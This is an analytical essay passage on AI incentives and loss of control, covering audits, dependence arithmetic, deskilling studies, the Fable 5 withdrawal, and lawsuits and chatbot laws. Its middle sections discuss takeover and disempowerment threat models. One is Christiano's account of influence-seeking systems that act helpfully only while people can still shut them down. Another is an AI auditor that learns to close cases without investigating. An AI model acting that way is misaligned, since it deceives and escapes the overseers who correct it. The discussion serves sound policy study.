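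Publishing a metric can also make it easier to game. If Facebook had published its ranking weights, spammers could have used them immediately. But publishers and political parties worked out what the system rewarded anyway, so secrecy hindered researchers more than it hindered those with the most to gain from gaming the system. The case for secrecy is stronger for tests of AI models, because a developer can train on a published test, even by accident. No company in the index disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

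None of these reasons justifies hiding everything in the table. An average from an A/B test doesn't reveal anyone's conversation, and competitors would gain little from learning that new versions must raise retention. Internal objections are a harder case, since testers may be less frank if they expect their comments to be published.

An audit can avoid much of this problem. The auditor sees the confidential records and gives the overseer only the answer to an agreed question. Suppose a company's testers objected to six models that had good A/B results. The auditor could read the objections, judge how serious they were and report how many of the six the company released. If it released all six despite serious objections, its testers evidently have little influence. The overseer would learn this without seeing the models or the testers' names. OpenAI could use such an audit to show that it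 has kept its promise to let testers' doubts block a launch.

For this to work, the auditor must choose which records to examine and be free to report a serious problem without the company's permission. Belli objects that current AI laws mostly let companies choose their own tests and define harmful behaviour themselves. He contrasts this with food safety, where the law defines what is safe and public authorities take their own samples.

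An audit also needs a clear question. European law requires the largest platforms to publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found these documents so long and legalistic that they built an AI tool to search them. Courts can force more specific disclosures, but the families suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict waited more than two years for an order covering records of the tool's design goals. An auditor could ask for such records while a company is still deciding whether to release a product, if its employees feel safe enough to say where to look.

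## Whether dependence makes the loss of control permanent

By the time an audit, a leak or a court order reveals that a system is optimizing for a harmful metric, people may already rely on that system. A business may have dismissed the staff who used to do the work and rebuilt its operations around the software. It can still withdraw the system, but doing so would cause much more disruption than at the start. Several AI researchers argue that this disruption could grow until nobody is willing to accept it. People could then lose control of AI permanently even if no system ever refused an order.

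### How delay closes the chance to intervene

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI system with a fault that does 10 units of harm in the first year. The harm grows by 20% a year as the hospitals use the system more. Withdrawing the system would do only 2 units of harm at the start, while the old staff and procedures are still in place, but that figure doubles with each year of delay. The numbers are illustrative.

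| Year | Harm | Cost of withdrawal | Does withdrawal pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 12 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 14.4 | 8 | Yes |
| 3 | 17.3 | 16 | Yes, just |
| 4 | 20.7 | 32 | No |
| 5 | 24.9 | 64 | No |

In year 4 the system does twice as much harm as it did at the start, yet the hospitals do better to keep it.

The result depends on the assumption that the cost of withdrawal grows faster than the harm. If the harm starts at *h* and grows at rate *g*, and the cost starts at *c* and grows at rate *k*, the chance to intervene closes after

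*t* = ln(*h*/*c*) / ln((1 + *k*)/(1 + *g*)) years.

With these numbers, *t* is about 3.2 years. If the cost of withdrawal grew by 50% a year instead of doubling, the hospitals would have 7.2 years. If it grew by only 20% a year, the same rate as the harm, the harm would always exceed the cost. Doubling the harm from the start would add just 1.4 years, so how fast the hospitals become dependent matters more than how bad the fault is.

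Finding the fault can use up much of this time. Facebook gave posts five points for each angry reaction, and the public learned of this about four years later. In the example, with a delay that long, the fault would be found only after withdrawal had stopped being worthwhile.

The example is too pessimistic in other respects. The hospitals compare the one-time cost of withdrawal with only one year's harm. If they also counted the following year's harm, withdrawal would still be worthwhile in year 4, though not in year 5. They also have no remedy except withdrawal, whereas real companies can often repair a fault and keep the product. Facebook, for example, eventually removed the points for angry reactions without losing any engagement. If the hospitals could repair their system for 3 units in any year, the rising cost of withdrawal would hardly matter.

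People can depend on a system without losing control of it. Rich countries can't do without electricity, but they can still inspect power stations, change the rules and repair the grid. A loss of control becomes permanent only if people can neither give the system up nor correct it.

### Lost skills

One reason withdrawing AI might become harder is that staff get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish medical centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. It compared 1,443 examinations that experienced doctors carried out without the software, either in the three months before its introduction or in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into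 cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after.

If lost skill explains the whole fall in detection, a few months of using AI led the doctors to miss adenomas in about one patient in 17. But the centres also carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the software's help, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before they started using it. This suggests that the patients or the working conditions may have changed as well.

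In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) later tested whether AI prevents people from learning a skill in the first place. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it, and they weren't significantly faster. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who let it write the code.

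In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand Turkish school students. Those who had practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse in a later exam than those who had practised without one. A chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

None of these studies lasted long enough to show whether people recover a lost skill with practice. An experienced doctor probably could, but someone who never learned the skill would have to start from the beginning. If 5% of a profession retired each year and no newcomer learned to work without AI, about 60% would still have the skill after ten years and 36% after twenty. That loss is serious but much slower than the doubling in the hospital example, so lost skills alone probably wouldn't end the chance to intervene within a few years.

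### Business reliance, investment and lobbying

Businesses also build their products and procedures around AI. In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) refers to a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people three days after its release. Anthropic has also announced that the IT firm TCS will give Claude models to 50,000 employees, and that another IT firm, DXC, will build Claude into systems that banks and airlines use. These announcements show that some businesses plan to rely heavily on AI, but they are not evidence of how badly those businesses would cope without it.

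Most businesses can replace one model more easily than they can stop using AI. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that in the week around the withdrawal, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that offers models from many developers, all came from Chinese companies. Price probably explains much of their appeal. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $50 for Fable 5. Competition between developers therefore makes it easier to withdraw a single faulty model, but it helps little if all the models share the fault or if the people who used to do the work have gone.

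Investors have a reason to resist a withdrawal because they would lose money. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). If a withdrawal reduced that value by a tenth, its owners would lose almost $100 billion. Once a company has sold shares to the public, its owners can include ordinary savers and pension funds, which might make a government more reluctant to act.

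But investment can also make a company easier to control. Bove argues that open hostility with the government could have obstructed Anthropic's stock market listing, which gave the company a reason to cooperate. Investors don't always protect the companies they invest in. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported the security problem that led to the withdrawal, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

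Companies can also spend money to prevent intervention. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict AI regulation. The industry is divided, however, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side of the debate. These sums show that companies that profit from AI can afford to make intervention politically difficult, though they don't show how much influence the money bought.

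### Corrections that stop working

Well before businesses relied on AI as they do now, *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described how people might lose the ability to correct it. Christiano starts from the difference between goals that people can measure quickly and goals they can't. A system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and recording which ones work, but it can't learn the same way to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the society he wants, because nobody can measure success soon enough. Machine learning therefore helps more with measurable goals than with other goals. The evidence from chatbots trained on users' reactions supports this premise well.

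Companies, governments and police forces then use AI to score better on their own proxies, and the scores gradually stop reflecting what people care about. A police force might reduce complaints at first by preventing crime, and later by hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. For a while, people notice such problems, fix the proxies and forbid the worst abuses. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

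The loss of control could become permanent if people also depend on AI to correct AI systems. Christiano expects this to happen because he thinks the systems will become too complex for people to correct. But the AI correcting them would also learn by trial and error and pursue something measurable. For example, if a police force used AI to find misconduct and rewarded it for closing cases, the AI might learn to close them without investigating. Eventually, many systems pursuing simple goals would resist any large attempt at reform.

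Companies have already automated some of the work of correcting AI systems. AI agents write new prompts for the mental health chatbot Ash, and software automatically blocks some of Claude Code's actions. But people still choose the targets in both cases and can take the work back. Christiano predicts that human reasoning will become too weak to do this as AI systems become more capable, but nobody has shown that it is too weak for current systems.

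He adds that people might not realise in time, because they would really be getting richer for a while and informed people could reasonably disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. A country that slowed down would also fall behind economically and militarily. This last claim assumes that other countries continue at full speed, which an agreement between the leading powers could prevent.

Christiano then describes a more sudden failure. Training might produce some systems that seek influence for themselves. Such a system would behave helpfully as long as people could shut it down, because helpful behaviour earns high scores and more responsibility. It would lose that reason to cooperate once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A war or a cyberattack could then start a series of failures that people couldn't stop. Christiano says he doesn't know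 how often training would produce systems like this.

Small accidents might persuade people to reduce their dependence on AI in time. But Christiano notes that if developers are good at fixing small failures, there may never be a medium-sized one to serve as a warning. The Hugging Face incident offers some hope, since OpenAI responded with expensive new monitoring. The monitoring improved supervision of the agents, but it did not make anyone less dependent on them.

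*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, adds a reason dependence might grow on its own. Organisations hand decisions to AI to keep up with competitors. Their work then becomes faster and more complicated, so people need more AI to manage it. Eventually, AI becomes so closely tied to essential services that removing it would cause great damage.

This feedback is plausible, but its strength depends on whether AI makes an organisation harder to understand. An agent that writes a million lines of code nobody has read would make it harder, while one that documents old software could make the organisation easier to run without AI. The same authors also propose that countries deter each other from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. This requires countries to be able to disable a project, which would be much easier before an economy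 relied on the AI it produced.

### Automated companies and their owners

In Christiano's account, AI systems pursue the wrong goals. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, argues in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) that competition could cause people to lose control even if no single system or company were mainly to blame. He imagines a "production web" of automated companies. It begins when businesses buy software that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do most of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind.

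The most automated companies then trade mainly with one another, because they can agree deals faster than companies run by people. They build factories, write their own software and replace almost all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages. The companies sell goods so cheaply that it is hard to prove in court that they harm consumers. Countries with loose rules attract them and prosper, so stricter countries relax their rules. By the time people realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, so many people depend on the companies that shutting them down would cause a civil war. The companies slowly use up farmland, water and other things that people need but machines don't.

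In one version of Critch's story, companies automate management before engineering, and in another, engineering before management. In a third, human-run banks automate to keep up instead of being bypassed. All the versions end the same way, because whichever company removes the next slow human step gains a competitive advantage. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues regardless of who carries out each part. Stopping one company would achieve little, because another would take its place.

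In the discussion that followed, Christiano asked why the owners would do so badly. A company whose AI does what its shareholders want would also automate, trade quickly and produce as much as possible, and would then give them the proceeds. If food or oxygen became scarce, it would work as hard to secure a supply as it did to build factories. Christiano argued that the story ends in disaster only if the AI has stopped doing what its owners want, in which case the main task is to align each system with its owner.

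Christiano also doubted that caring for people would disadvantage a company much. He estimated that if most people saved 99% of their income and he saved 95%, his share of the world's wealth would fall by only about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the fall is only about 31%. An owner could therefore spend five times as large a share of income on human needs as others do, for a very long time, without being outcompeted.

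Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that competition can gradually reduce it. In his example, an automated chief executive would at first consult the board regularly. Because the consultations would slow the company down, the board would tell it to act without them, even if it warned that its decisions would match the board's wishes less closely. Every board might want all the others to stop doing this, but they could fail to reach an agreement, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Christiano answered that an AI that satisfies the board from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment.

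They disagree mainly about how much consultation would slow a company's growth. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and one grows by 10% a year without consulting its board while the other, more cautious, consults and grows by 9%. After 20 years, the cautious company still has about 45% of their combined business. If the first company instead grew by 50% a year and the cautious one by 10%, the cautious company's share would fall below 18% in five years. Critch's argument depends on a growth advantage closer to the second case. It is also stronger if the owners can't tell when their AI has started to drift, since they would then see only that consultation slows growth.

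Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought governments would intervene. A few countries have most of the world's economic and military power, and their leaders have regulated companies to prevent far smaller harms than human extinction. If the leaders' AI advisers were honest, they would warn that the race would kill the leaders too. Critch answered that each shift away from human control might be too small to prompt a meeting between rival governments, although the shifts would add up. Shulman's objection is strong for an obvious catastrophe, but weaker for a change that makes most people richer for decades.

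### Systems that no longer need people

Critch's story doesn't explain why governments and culture would also stop serving people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to function. Even a dictatorship that needs taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers has to keep them reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate, since workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire.

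If AI does the work, institutions lose this reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that about 60% of American national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and that consumers account for around 70% of spending. Most people can influence what the economy produces because they have wages to spend. Without wages, they would have much less to spend unless there were a great deal of redistribution.

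Companies would have several incentives to make this change. AI can be copied cheaply and works without rest. Employers pay taxes on human workers and must follow safety and minimum wage laws, whereas few such costs apply to AI. Companies and students may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would weaken human workers before AI could do their jobs. This last prediction fits the concern that newcomers will never learn to work without AI, but the studies of programmers and students tested only individual learning and did not examine employers' choices.

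According to the final part of the argument, people might fail to reverse the change. Rich companies could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which could in turn make them richer. AI-generated culture could also change what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would need its citizens less, so it would have less reason to respond to their complaints. Institutions could normally correct one another, but all of them would be becoming less dependent on people at the same time.

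Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people live well but control a shrinking share of a growing economy. If the economy grew a thousandfold while humanity's share fell from all of it to 1%, people would have ten times as much as before. They might be less powerful than the machines around them but better able to achieve most of their own goals. In the absolute case, people struggle to afford basic needs, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

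Christiano's question to Critch is a serious challenge here too. If people still own the AI companies, they still have an income when wages fall to zero. Owners could lose influence only if their AI disobeyed them, governments took their property, or they gave up control voluntarily. Ownership might be very unequal, which would be bad for everyone else, but a few rich people would still have control. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI labour may be too fast and complex for its owners to supervise. That could well be true, but then supervision is the central problem, and good alignment and monitoring methods would prevent much of the danger.

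Another weak point is the claim that people will have less deliberate influence once institutions need them less, because AI could also increase that influence. An honest assistant could explain a thousand-page bill to a voter, and software could check a company's records faster than any auditor. Whether this outweighs the loss of strikes and other leverage depends on who controls the assistants, since voters would gain little from one that the government had designed to reassure them.

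History offers only partial evidence. Governments that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens, and many of them are autocratic, which supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument. But Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil. Its institutions were already strong, so the order of events may matter. If people establish their claims on AI income and their right to oversee AI while institutions still need their work, they have a better chance of keeping both. But even Norway depends on its people as workers and soldiers. As Kulveit and colleagues correctly say, no society has yet tried to do without them, so nobody has tested whether votes and property rights alone would be enough.

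All four arguments depend on predictions about systems more capable and more widespread than today's. Markets may also reward companies that keep AI under control, at least where customers can notice failures and leave. The case for a gradual loss of influence is good because it requires only ordinary incentives, but the case for permanence is weaker because it requires owners, voters and governments all to fail, and to keep failing after the harm has become obvious.

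### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 shows how quickly a government can still intervene. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Most of the dates and times below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Axios.

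| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models |
| 11 June | Amazon told officials that its researchers had got around the safeguards |
| 12 June, about 5:20 p.m. | The government barred all foreign nationals from using the models |
| 12 June, by about 10 p.m. | Users lost access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
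| 30 June | The government lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide |

Officials first spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but it refused. Access ended within five hours of the formal order. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, and nobody had built a more precise control, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide.

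This is strong evidence that a government can stop a model that runs on its developer's computers, even if the developer objects. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of dependence, because the models had been available for only three days, so hardly anyone could have reorganised a business around them, and Anthropic's other models still worked. In the hospital example, this was like intervening in year 0. A harder test would be to withdraw every advanced model at once, or one that hospitals had relied on for five years. OpenAI found it much harder to retire GPT-4o once users had become attached to it.

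The return of the models doesn't prove that dependence forced the government to lift the restriction. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) takes the reversal as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Anthropic's tests support part of this explanation. Several less capable models could find the software flaws that Amazon reported Fable had found, and every model Anthropic tested could demonstrate how to exploit the one flaw in question. The tested models included Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer, and Anthropic's much smaller Haiku 4.5.

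Axios reports that Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report, also thought the response was out of proportion. She said the researchers had asked questions that defenders of computer systems would normally ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem when it should have fixed it or paused access. If Anthropic and Moussouris are right, the government gave up little by letting the models return, because withdrawing them had prevented little harm.

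In response to the intervention, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to share information about attempts to get around their safeguards. In this case, people could fix the fault without giving up the model for good.

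The government was better at intervening than at deciding when to intervene. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because officials had no formal test or agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review also questions the legal basis. It says the export rules fit the case poorly, and notes that in May 2025 the government rescinded a rule that would have created a category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic objected but complied, so the models went offline without a court ruling on the legal question.

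One person familiar with the events called the result a "de-facto licensing regime" and told Axios that companies wouldn't defy the White House. Later that month, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The administration intervened before the public had access to the model, when there was even less dependence to overcome. This is evidence against the claim that competition has already made governments powerless over leading AI companies.

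The withdrawal could still make later withdrawals less effective. Forrester's *Total Recall* advises businesses to consider who can switch off a model they use, and with how little warning. They can reduce this risk by downloading a model and running it on their own computers. Gordon reports that shares in the Chinese developer Knowledge Atlas rose by more than 30% on the first trading day after the withdrawal, when it released a new downloadable model and advertised that nobody could take it away. The release may explain some of that rise, and Chinese models were already popular. But foreign governments had another reason to look for alternatives, since institutions in about 15 countries had received access to Mythos through an Anthropic programme and then lost it. Conner notes that it is still unclear whether the later American framework allows developers to share models with foreign governments.

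A business with several suppliers depends less on any one of them, so withdrawing a faulty model is less disruptive. But downloadable models make a recall much harder. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the best models, so a government that withdrew a leading model might have only about that long before people could download something similar. If someone then found a serious fault in the downloadable model, its developer could publish a corrected version but couldn't make anyone install it.

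## Changing the incentives through law, liability and product design

Changing the incentives that make a faulty model likely is better than relying on a government to recall it, because by then people may depend on the model or have downloaded it. Product teams can choose better metrics, and courts and legislatures can make companies pay for more of the harm they cause or disclose more of what they know. Rules that bind a whole industry can also reduce what a careful company loses to a careless rival.

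### Better metrics and what they cost

Instead of predicting only what people will click on, a platform can ask a sample of users whether each post was worth their time and train a model to predict the answers for every other post. Under Facebook's 2018 weights, the photo of a friend's dog scored 0.60 and the insult to a politician scored 1.50. Suppose users have a 70% chance of calling the photo worth their time and a 20% chance of saying so about the insult. If the platform adds this probability to the score with a weight *W*, the photo ranks first when

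0.60 + 0.7*W* > 1.50 + 0.2*W*,

which means *W* must be above 1.8. With a smaller weight, the insult stays on top. A company could therefore truthfully advertise that it ranks posts using surveys while giving the surveys too little weight to matter.

Facebook tried something similar in 2020. In the November New York Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, Roose, Isaac and Frenkel reported that the company had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world and trained a model to demote the bad ones. This worked, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker version, which left more of the bad posts in the feed but didn't reduce visits, and Facebook adopted it.

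Design changes that benefit users often reduce engagement only slightly, as Stray and colleagues found when they tested alternative rankings. The effect also depends on how long the company waits. An internal Meta presentation in May 2020 linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent, according to the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court. But Meta's analysts later reported in *Notifications: why less is more* (2022) that sending fewer notifications reduced visits at first but increased them after about a year. If Meta had relied on a short A/B test, it would have rejected a change that was good for both users and the company.

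A chatbot company could ask users, a month after giving them advice, whether it had turned out well, but getting enough answers is difficult. If the company asks 10,000 users and 5% reply, the result is accurate only to within about four percentage points. If 2% of users are susceptible to manipulation, only about ten of the 500 replies would come from them. Such a survey can reveal a general decline in the quality of advice, but it could easily miss severe harm to a few people.

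Companies can also limit how far they optimise an imperfect metric, as Meta did with its AI characters and Slingshot AI did with Ash. Both still reported gains in engagement or retention, so such limits seem to do little commercial harm.

Better metrics can take away things people value. When Facebook users switched to a chronological feed, they saw more content from untrustworthy sources, so a feed without personalisation may not be safer for teenagers. The larger problem is that a company can drop a better metric as soon as it becomes expensive, unless someone else makes the old metric expensive too.

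### How large a penalty has to be

In the game between two AI developers, a firm that cuts testing gains 20 whatever its rival does. Suppose a law imposes a penalty *F* on each firm that cuts testing. The table gives one firm's payoff.

| | Rival tests fully | Rival cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests fully | 50 | 10 |
| Firm cuts testing | 70 − *F* | 30 − *F* |

If *F* is above 20, the firm does better by testing fully, whatever its rival does. With a penalty of 25, cutting earns 45 against a careful rival, while testing fully earns 50. Against a careless rival, cutting earns 5 and testing fully earns 10. Both firms therefore test fully and earn 50 each, compared with 30 each without the law, and neither pays the penalty.

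This assumes that the authorities always catch a firm that cuts testing. If they catch it with probability *d*, the expected penalty is *dF*, so the law works only if

*F* > 20/*d*.

With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty must be above 40 to deter a firm. With a 10% chance, it must be above 200, which is twice the value of the whole market. A firm can't pay more than it has, so raising the penalty beyond that doesn't add deterrence. If both firms cut testing and have no other assets, each has only 30 to lose, and the law deters them only if the chance of detection is above two-thirds. Lawsuits face the same limit, where *d* is the chance that a victim notices the harm, traces it to the company, sues and wins.

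A penalty that applies to only one firm can still leave most customers with the less tested product. If firm A faces a penalty of 25 and firm B faces none, A tests fully and earns 10, while B cuts testing, gets most of the customers and earns 70.

### Lawsuits over addictive design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs have therefore sued over design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) explains. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman, known as K.G.M., who had used social media compulsively since childhood. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%, according to Michigan Public's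 *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta and YouTube both appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

Meta's share of the award was $4.2 million, which is trivial for the company, but social media firms face thousands of similar lawsuits, and 2,000 awards of that size would cost Meta $8.4 billion. This prospect may explain why so few cases have reached a verdict. According to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026), the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with every company. Another Los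 Angeles trial, with two teenage plaintiffs, began in October. Meta settled with both by 30 October, and Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported three days later that Snapchat's owner had settled too. These settlements compensated the plaintiffs but did not establish whether the designs were unlawful.

New Mexico instead sued Meta for misleading the public. In March a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. In August the judge ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay a further $567 million, including $420 million for treating young people (Fortune, 2026). The judge awarded less than the state requested, partly because other platforms had contributed to the harm.

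Meta had measured some of this harm itself, and an internal presentation from 2022 classed 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram each week as showing signs of problematic use. The judge found that features including autoplay, infinite scroll and push notifications made the product "irresistibly compelling" for many adolescents, but refused to restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or the recommendation algorithm. One reason was that these features determine how users see content, so an order could violate Section 230 or the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The other was that only Meta was before the court, and limiting features that every platform uses could have damaged the company without protecting the teenagers who moved to its competitors.

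The judge chose milder measures. Meta must stop most notifications to minors at night and during school hours and hide "like" counts by default. It must also limit minors to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, an average of three hours a day, which affects only heavy users. The judge rejected the state's request for an independent monitor because the proposed standards were too vague, and told Meta to report on its own compliance twice a year. The order covers only children in New Mexico, and Meta said it would appeal, PBS reports.

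There is some evidence that the lawsuit changed Meta's conduct before the judgment. The judge noted that Meta had significantly improved its protections for adolescents during the case. Public criticism and new laws elsewhere may also have contributed, but a company that expects to explain its design to a jury has a good reason to improve it first.

### Meta's settlement and the problem of switching apps

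In August, eight days into another trial, Meta settled with the attorneys general of 47 states and several territories without admitting wrongdoing. Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, with the larger sum due only if competitors agree to similar terms (Minnesota Attorney General, 2026). Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that a federal judge has approved the deal.

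*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, calling the settlement proof that "the prospect of paying real money works". But Meta will pay over ten years, so the minimum comes to only about $1.2 billion a year, or roughly 0.6% of its 2025 revenue. The changes to its products may matter more than the money.

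Meta will limit teenagers to a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and block them from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The apps will also interrupt long sessions with pauses, starting after 15 minutes. For five years, an independent auditor will assess both whether Meta has introduced the measures and whether they work, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement With Meta* (2026). This is a stronger check than the one in the New Mexico order, because a company could introduce every required feature without helping anyone.

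Researchers applied the deal's rules to records of teenagers' past app use to estimate how much it could achieve. *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* (Spangler, 2026) reports their results, which appeared in the Journal of the American Medical Association in November.

| Effect of the rules | Meta's two apps only | Five major platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers who would reach the two-hour limit | 7.7% | 63.1% |
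| Use prevented on days of heavy use | 58 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Use blocked on late nights | 10 minutes | 37 minutes |

Meta's apps accounted for only 19.7% of the teenagers' time on the five platforms. The researchers describe their figures as an outer limit because parents can lift the restrictions and teenagers can switch apps. Meta wrote in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another."

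To address this problem, some of the settlement's terms depend on what competitors do. If competitors adopt comparable rules, the daily limit falls to one hour and the states collect almost $5 billion more. In the two-firm game, this amounts to a promise to be more careful if the other firm is too, which is a sensible response to the risk of losing users. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, objects that Meta is in effect paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its rivals, and knows of no precedent. TikTok's later settlement with Alabama also pays the state much more if enough other states settle, but requires weaker changes to the product.

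Keller adds that private agreements let officials obtain restrictions that the First Amendment might stop them from enacting, and that users have no chance to challenge these restrictions. These are serious objections to how the states made the rules. A legislature could apply similar limits to every platform after a public debate, though courts might strike them down.

### Rules for companion chatbots

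States have moved faster on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. At least 11 had passed laws by the middle of 2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). New York's came first, in November 2025. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) says the law requires companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, refer users who show them to crisis services, and regularly remind all users that they are talking to AI. Only New York's attorney general can enforce it, while California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also lets individuals sue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

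Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 take effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, both require disclosures and procedures for handling self-harm, and both allow private lawsuits. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that the Oregon and Washington laws also regulate design and the optimisation of engagement. Washington's law is the most prescriptive of the three and California's the most limited, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

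The newer rules address a more important cause of harm. Cheng and colleagues found that telling people whether a reply came from a human or an AI did not change how much flattery affected their judgement, so reminders alone probably won't protect users from flattery. A restriction on training for engagement could protect them, but it is harder to enforce. Outsiders can see whether a reminder appears on the screen, but not which reward a company used in training. It is too early to say whether these laws have reduced harm.

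Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, illustrates the limits of lawsuits. Plaintiffs claim that its products contributed to several teenagers' suicides. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Disney opened the bidding for a licence to its technology at $20 million while hiring much of its staff. The product may therefore remain in use even though the company can no longer pay much compensation.

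Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to impose a duty of care requiring companies to test for foreseeable harms to minors before release and publish the results. This would depend less on whether a company can pay for harm afterward. The group also warns that teenagers may prefer chatbots with fewer safeguards. A federal rule would make such chatbots harder to find from American companies, but teenagers could still use foreign services or models they run themselves. Strict rules might also lead companies to turn away teenagers who would have benefited from a chatbot.

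### State laws on reporting and audits

Penalties work better when violations are likely to be detected, so three states require the largest AI developers to disclose more about safety. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main differences between their laws.

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
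| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
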